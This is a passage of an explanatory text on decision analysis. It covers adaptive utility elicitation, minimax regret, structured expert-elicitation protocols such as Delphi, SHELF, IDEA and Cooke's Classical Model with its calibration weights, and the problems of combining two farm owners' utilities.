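The expected result is 0.75 × 0.925 + 0.25 × 0.85 ≈ 0.906, so the question is worth about 0.006. Asking whether v is above 0.5 would remove more of the uncertainty about v, but it would be worth nothing because neither answer could improve the choice. Even after a "no", the market would be as good as the contract.

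*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) proves that the best question about an outcome always uses a value at which two strategies are equally good, as 0.25 is here, so the computer has to consider only a limited number of questions. It updates the distribution after each answer and stops when the expected loss from accepting the current recommendation falls below a chosen limit.

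They tested the method on decisions about prenatal testing. The tests can detect Down's syndrome but carry a risk of miscarriage, and the best choice depends heavily on how a woman views these two outcomes. Doctors had often used one utility function for everyone and recommended testing for all women over 35. The model had 108 outcomes, and an earlier study had recorded the utilities of 51 pregnant women. Chajewska and colleagues estimated the distribution from four fifths of the women, then used the stored utilities of the rest to answer the computer's questions. They repeated this for each fifth and for different ages, which produced the ranges below:

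| | Looser limit on expected loss | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Most questions for anyone | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest loss for anyone | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The questions should also have been fairly easy. The chance in the first gamble was typically 0.41 away from the chance at which the woman would have been indifferent, and the average difference over 20 questions was 0.21.

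The averages are good, but a loss of 0.28 is more than a quarter of the difference in utility between the worst outcome and the best. The women who lost most were presumably those with unusual utilities, because the computer stops asking questions early when it predicts that a woman's utilities will resemble the others'. Chajewska and colleagues also assumed that utilities do not depend on age, that one outcome's utility provides no information about another's, and that every answer is correct. With data from only 51 women, they could not reliably estimate a more realistic distribution.

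Braziunas and Boutilier applied the same idea to their car-rental problem with 26 attributes. They used the structure of its GAI model to choose each question in about a second. Simulated customers answered the questions, which were all local gambles. After 50 questions, the method had cut the shortfall in the recommended car's utility by at least half for all three starting distributions. Asking about randomly chosen combinations cut it by at most 20%, even after 100 questions.

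This test assumed that the facilitator already knew the utilities of the complete outcomes that put the local values on a common scale. Those utilities are among the hardest to elicit. The computer also looked only one question ahead. After 20 to 30 questions on average, no single further question had any expected value, although the answers to two together might have changed the recommendation. From then on, the computer chose questions at random.

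### Choosing questions by the worst case

A facilitator who knows nothing about other people's utilities can use minimax regret instead. The regret of an option is the most utility the respondent could lose by choosing it instead of the best alternative, given the answers so far:

regret(x) = the largest possible value of u(y) − u(x),

over every available option y and every utility function that fits the answers. The facilitator recommends the option with the smallest regret.

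If v can be anything from 0 to 1, the market's regret is 0.05, because at v = 0 the market is worth 0.80 and the contract 0.85. The contract's regret is 0.15, because at v = 1 the market is worth 1 and the contract is still worth 0.85. The market is therefore the recommended choice, and the farmer cannot lose more than 0.05 by choosing it, compared with the contract.

Braziunas and Boutilier choose questions by comparing the recommended option with the one the user could most regret not choosing. They find the utility whose uncertainty contributes most to the gap between the two, and ask whether it is above the middle of its possible range. For the farmer, the first question would be whether v is above 0.5. If it isn't, a second question would ask whether v is above 0.25. The rule can therefore take one more question than asking about the threshold directly, but a computer can apply it quickly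 to hundreds of utilities.

This method cut a simulated customer's largest possible loss on the car-rental problem to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The easiest questions, which ask which of two partial outcomes the customer prefers, were very effective for about the first ten questions. After that, good progress also required questions with gambles.

The two criteria can lead to different choices. If v averaged 0.1 in records of similar farmers, the market's expected utility would be 0.82 and the contract would be better on average. The market would still be the choice under minimax regret, because v could be near 1.

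| | Expected value of information | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Needed at the start | a distribution of the respondent's possible utilities | a range for each utility |
| Recommended option | highest expected utility on average | smallest possible loss |
| Reason to stop | expected loss is small enough | largest possible loss is small enough |
| Main risk | the respondent is unlike the people behind the distribution | a very unlikely utility determines the advice |

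Minimax regret seems safer for a single farmer with no comparable records. A clinic that advises hundreds of similar patients can reasonably use a distribution, provided it asks more questions when a patient's answers look unusual.

Both methods treat every answer as final, even though Sempere and Baron found contradictions. Braziunas and Boutilier note that their value-of-information method never selects a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. This saves time, but mistakes go undetected. The facilitator should therefore add a few questions that the computer would leave out, especially about the answers that decided the recommendation. If the farmer wrongly says that v is above 0.25 when it is really 0.24, the loss from choosing the market is only 0.002. If v is really 0, the loss is 0.05, but a second question, worded differently, has a good chance of exposing the mistake.

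## Combining the answers of several people

Asking someone else the same question can also expose a mistaken answer. Suppose three agronomists estimate the probability of a high yield under the same conditions as 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85. Each CPT entry must be a single number, so the facilitator must either calculate one from the three answers or ask the agronomists to agree on one. Discussion lets them share evidence, but junior experts may defer to senior ones, and a forceful speaker may prevail without knowing the most. The wish to agree can also make a group's answer overconfident, an effect psychologists call groupthink.

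### Four protocols

The Delphi method began at the Rand Corporation in the early 1950s, in a study for the US Air Force. Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues (2016), in *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment*, describe its usual form:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. The facilitator sends everyone the answers and reasons without names.
3. The experts revise their answers, still alone.
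4. After two or three rounds, the facilitator averages the final answers.

Anonymity protects the group from dominant personalities and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that Delphi groups generally do better than groups that talk freely, at least on short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities. But experts who never meet are harder to train. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan) describes a first attempt by the European Food Safety Authority to elicit probability distributions this way. The Authority emailed detailed instructions, and the answers showed that the experts had either not read or not understood them.

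The Sheffield framework (SHELF) brings four to eight experts together:

1. The experts review a dossier of the evidence and practise answering.
2. Each one privately writes down a plausible range for the quantity, then a median and quartiles, which divide the range into four equally likely parts.
3. The facilitator reveals all the answers, and the experts explain their differences.
4. The group agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" might believe after hearing the discussion.

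The imaginary observer lets the experts agree on one distribution without pretending to share the same beliefs. The facilitator watches for groupthink by comparing the result with the experts' private answers. In one workshop, five experts judged how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in the UK would change by 2035. They agreed on a 0.2 chance of a rise above 4%, although only one of them had privately put the chance below 0.25. O'Hagan, the facilitator, recalls that the experts had reasons for the lower figure, but the written record omits those reasons.

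In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts investigate the question and answer privately, discuss their differences with a facilitator, and then estimate again in private. The facilitator combines the second answers with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) apply the protocol to natural resource management in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They attribute the slow spread of structured protocols to a shortage of worked examples.

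In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the experts do not see one another's answers. They also answer calibration questions, whose true answers the facilitator knows or will soon learn, and those who do better on these questions get more weight in the final average.

| Protocol | When experts see one another's answers | How the answers become one | Main error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | between rounds, without names | average of the last private answers | deference to powerful people |
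| SHELF | after the private answers | agreement on an impartial observer's view | early speakers setting the group's answer |
| IDEA | after the first private answers | average of the second private answers | pressure to agree |
| Classical Model | never | average weighted by test scores | too much influence for overconfident experts |

Nobody knows which protocol is the most accurate. O'Hagan points out that a proper test would have to randomly assign many real experts to the protocols and ask them about quantities whose true values later became known.

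### From calibration questions to weights

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the scores work. For each calibration question, the expert gives three values, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them. An agronomist might say 6, 7.5 and 9 tonnes per hectare for a neighbouring county's wheat yield. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% above the highest. The analyst compares these expected shares with the actual ones by calculating

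T = 2M × D,

where M is the number of questions and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the actual shares from the expected ones, the measure that Blomaard and colleagues used for rebuilt tables.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, the best possible pattern is 1, 4, 4 and 1, which gives a T of about 0.89 and a score of 0.83.

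An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so an information score rewards narrower ones. For a percentage that could be anywhere from 0 to 100, the answers 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, while 30, 50 and 70 score only 0.55. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Here are three invented agronomists, with a cut-off of 0.05:

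| Agronomist | True values in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 0.005 | 0 |

C's ranges should have contained nine of the ten true values but contained only four, so it is reasonable to give C no weight. Giving A twice as much weight as B is harder to justify. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with the same patterns as A and B whose answers differed only in four medians, and warn against concluding that one is much better calibrated than the other. They recommend at least 15 calibration questions where time allows, instead of the eight to ten that Cooke first suggested.

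The calibration questions should also resemble the questions whose answers will be used in the network. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were better at assessing single quantities tended to be worse at assessing the dependence between quantities. A CPT describes how one variable depends on others. An agronomist who predicts average yields well might still misjudge how far pests reduce them, so at least some of the calibration questions should ask about yields under stated conditions.

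The score can also be misleading when the questions are closely related. If all ten are about neighbouring counties in the same year, one unexpected drought can push every true value into the bottom band and make a good expert look bad. In simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), a test using the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. Corrected scores removed most of the excess rejections. Calleo also estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in three social science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

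### Whether unequal weights are better

One reason to weight experts unequally is that they differ so much. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in older studies had calibration scores below 0.05. They compared performance weights with equal weights in 63 studies with at least ten calibration questions. Performance weights gave a clearly better calibrated result in 51% of the studies and a worse one in 8%, with little difference in the rest.

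These comparisons are biased towards performance weights, because the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this criticism of an earlier comparison, in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. It adds that the comparison measured success by the same product of calibration and information that determines the weights.

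Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, answered the first objection by calculating weights from 80% of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. They repeated this for many splits in each of 49 studies. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 studies. However, their average calibration score was lower (0.43 against 0.54), so the advantage came entirely from narrower distributions.

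Narrow distributions matter less for a CPT than for many other uses. If an agronomist thinks that a high yield occurs in 60% to 80% of certain seasons, the network normally uses only a single figure such as 0.70. The results for single estimates are therefore more relevant. Cooke and colleagues compared the plain average of the experts' medians with the medians of the combined distributions. The plain average's typical error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted distributions' medians and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted ones. Switching from performance weights to equal weights therefore increased the typical error by only about 13% (1.65/1.46 ≈ 1.13). Most of the improvement came from combining whole distributions instead of best guesses.

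Some experts really are better than others, though advocates of equal weights may reply that differences in performance are mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested for luck by randomly reassigning answers among the members of each panel. If luck explained the differences, experts in the shuffled panels should have differed about as much as those in the real ones, but the real differences were far larger than chance allowed. O'Hagan still objects that even these tests predict how well experts answer calibration questions, not how well they estimate the quantities that the decision depends on.

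Performance weights therefore seem worth the effort when one expert is clearly better than the others. Across the 49 studies, they roughly doubled the combined score when the best expert received all the weight, and raised it by a factor of 1.4 in the other studies.

### Two networks elicited with IDEA

Blomaard and colleagues describe how researchers used IDEA to elicit two of the networks in their reconstruction tests. Ten experts supplied 32 values for a network about pollinators in the UK, giving a best estimate and an interval for each value in two rounds. Honey bee abundance, which depended on weather, disease and the environment, accounted for 16 of the values. The researchers had planned more than two states for each parent but cut the number to two so the group could finish in time. The experts' calibration scores did not differ significantly, so the researchers weighted everyone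 equally.

Five experts supplied 48 values for the network about household food security in Victoria. They also answered calibration questions, and the researchers weighted each expert by performance on those questions. The pollinator team's approach, which is to test the experts and weight them unequally only if their scores clearly differ, seems a good general rule.

Averaging tables can change a conclusion on which the experts agree. Suppose one agronomist gives many pests a probability of 0.2, and a low yield a probability of 0.9 when there are many pests. Another gives 0.6 and 0.3. In both networks, the probability of many pests and a low yield together is 0.18. Averaging the tables gives 0.4 and 0.6, which raises that probability to 0.24. The facilitator can avoid this by keeping a separate network for each expert and averaging the conclusions. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative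 forecasting methods* describes a project in which Stiber and colleagues did this, giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters. The forecasters had to agree on the graph first.

### Building the graph as a group

Nicholson and colleagues used Delphi to build a graph as well as its probabilities. Eight health experts worked online on a network for deciding how to test migrants to Australia for tuberculosis. The experts judged whether each variable directly influenced each of the others. With eight variables there were 56 such questions, but sorting the variables by time reduced the number to 34, since a future illness cannot cause a present one. The modellers counted each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, and kept the arrows with a total score of at least 3.

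Exchanging reasons helped with the arrow from age to blood test result. Some experts explained that the test is less reliable in the young and the old, and another changed a "no" vote after reading this. But the vote left out the obvious arrow to the test result from the decision to test. Several experts had not understood that "no result" was one of the possible states, and the modellers had to add the arrow.

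The experts then judged 18 of the 138 rows of probabilities, and the modellers interpolated most of the others. The experts' answers moved closer together in the second round on all but one question. This does not show that the answers became more accurate, because people can converge on a wrong answer. A similar network that a modeller had built by hand gave migrants a 16% chance of latent infection in a few years' time, compared with 6% in the Delphi network, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

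The same research group later developed software called BARD, which requires people to finish their own version of each step before seeing anyone else's. Korb and colleagues randomly assigned 256 people to work either in teams using BARD or alone with ordinary office software. On three reasoning problems, the teams outscored the individuals by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. The trial does not show how much of this gain came from teamwork and how much from building a network, because the people working alone did neither. In an earlier experiment, people using BARD alone beat a control group by 0.8 standard deviations, so the network probably explains part of the gain. The problems also stated the probabilities, so the trial did not test whether groups are better at eliciting them.

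### Using the protocols for utilities

Suppose the farm has two owners, Ruth and Tom, who disagree about how much soil health matters. Asking each owner privately first is as useful for utilities as it is for probabilities, because Ruth cannot defer to an answer she has not seen. Exchanging reasons also helps. Tom might point out that poor soil will burden whoever inherits the farm, and Ruth, who had not thought of this, might raise her utility for better soil in a private second round. Anonymity is impossible with two people but could work in a cooperative of forty.

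Delphi and IDEA therefore work for utilities up to the point where they average the answers. SHELF's final step, in which the experts agree on what an impartial observer would conclude, becomes a different task. The observer can weigh two agronomists' evidence because both are describing the same harvest. To combine Ruth's and Tom's preferences, the observer would have to choose how much weight to give each person's wishes, which can't be decided from evidence about the farm.

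The Classical Model's weights do not transfer to utilities, because a utility has no true value to score it against. The facilitator could score the owners' coherence instead, but consistent answers do not entitle Ruth to a larger say over a farm that they both own. Hanea and Nane note that when an expert gets a weight of zero, other experts have usually contributed the same knowledge. But when utilities are combined, a person with a weight of zero loses their say in the decision.

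### Why utilities cannot simply be averaged

Even equal weights fail if the owners' scales do not match. Suppose they must choose between options A and B:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tom, with his scale doubled | 0 | 1.6 |
| New total | 1 | 1.6 |

Doubling Tom's scale changes the group's choice from A to B but leaves his preferences the same, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. No question about Tom's own choices could show which scale should be added to Ruth's. Agronomists' probabilities do not have this problem, because certainty is 1 for everyone. The problem was extreme in Sempere's experiment, where the ranges of the researchers' scales differed by several orders of magnitude.

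### Separating facts from values

Before combining utilities, the facilitator should find out what the owners disagree about. If Ruth wants to spray and Tom does not, they may value soil health equally but expect different amounts of damage. That is a disagreement about facts, and an agronomist's evidence may end it. If they expect the same damage and still disagree, more evidence will not help. Averaging Ruth's utility of 0.9 and Tom's of 0.1 gives 0.5, the same as if both had said 0.5, so the average does not show that they disagree.

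Agreement can be misleading too. Suppose a company offers to buy a field for either a campsite or a solar farm, and has not said which. Ruth would like the campsite and hate the solar farm, while Tom feels the opposite. On a scale where keeping the field is 0, each gives the development they like a utility of 1 and the other −2. Each is also 90% sure of getting the one they like, so for both of them selling has an expected utility of

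0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7.

Ruth and Tom both want to sell. But averaging their beliefs makes each development 50% likely, and averaging their utilities gives each development a utility of −0.5, so in the combined model selling has a lower expected utility than not selling. This result is probably right, since Ruth and Tom agree only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about the company's plans. The facilitator should ask the company about its plans before relying on either the agreement or the average.

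### Proposals for a common scale

The simplest proposal is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. This ignores how much each person has at stake, which may be far more for Ruth if she depends on the farm for her income and Tom has a salary in the city. The result also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Tom gives B only 0.8 because the list includes an outcome he prefers. If that outcome becomes impossible and the facilitator redraws the scale, his utility for B rises to 1 and the two options tie, although neither owner has changed their mind about A or B. Analysts can equalise the standard deviations of people's utilities instead of the ranges, but then adding several similar outcomes to the list can change how much each person's preferences count.

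Health economists often use shared anchors, with death at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone. They can then average the answers of thousands of people, but only by assuming that the difference between death and full health is worth the same to each person. On the farm, no outcome is obviously as bad for Ruth as for Tom.

Using money as the unit for comparing people's preferences favours people with more money. Suppose Ruth would pay $5,000 to get A instead of B, and Tom would pay $8,000 to get B instead of A. B wins by this measure, but if Tom is five times as rich as Ruth, $8,000 may be the smaller sacrifice.

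The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining an equal chance of being either person, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, and choosing the option that would seem best. This addresses the right question, but two people who try it sincerely can reach different answers, and no observation will show which is right.

John Nash's bargaining solution avoids the comparison by multiplying people's gains instead of adding them. Each gain is measured from what the person would get if there were no agreement. Suppose that is 0 for both owners, and a compromise, C, gives Ruth 0.6 and Tom 0.5. The products are

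- A: 1 × 0 = 0
- B: 0 × 0.8 = 0
- C: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

Doubling Tom's scale doubles every product, so C still wins. The objection is that this method gives people more if they would do better without an agreement. Another compromise, D, gives Ruth 0.3 and Tom 0.7. Its product is 0.21, so it loses to C. If Tom could get 0.4 without an agreement, C's product would fall to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and D's to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so D would win.

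A facilitator can sometimes avoid choosing between these proposals by treating the scale as one more uncertain number. Let k be the weight of Tom's utilities relative to Ruth's. Between A and B alone, B has the higher total only if

0.8 × k > 1,

which means that k must be above 1.25. If every proposal that the owners find reasonable puts k below 1.25, they can choose A without settling on an exact scale. If the proposals fall on both sides, the facilitator should show Ruth and Tom both recommendations and let them decide how much each of them should count.
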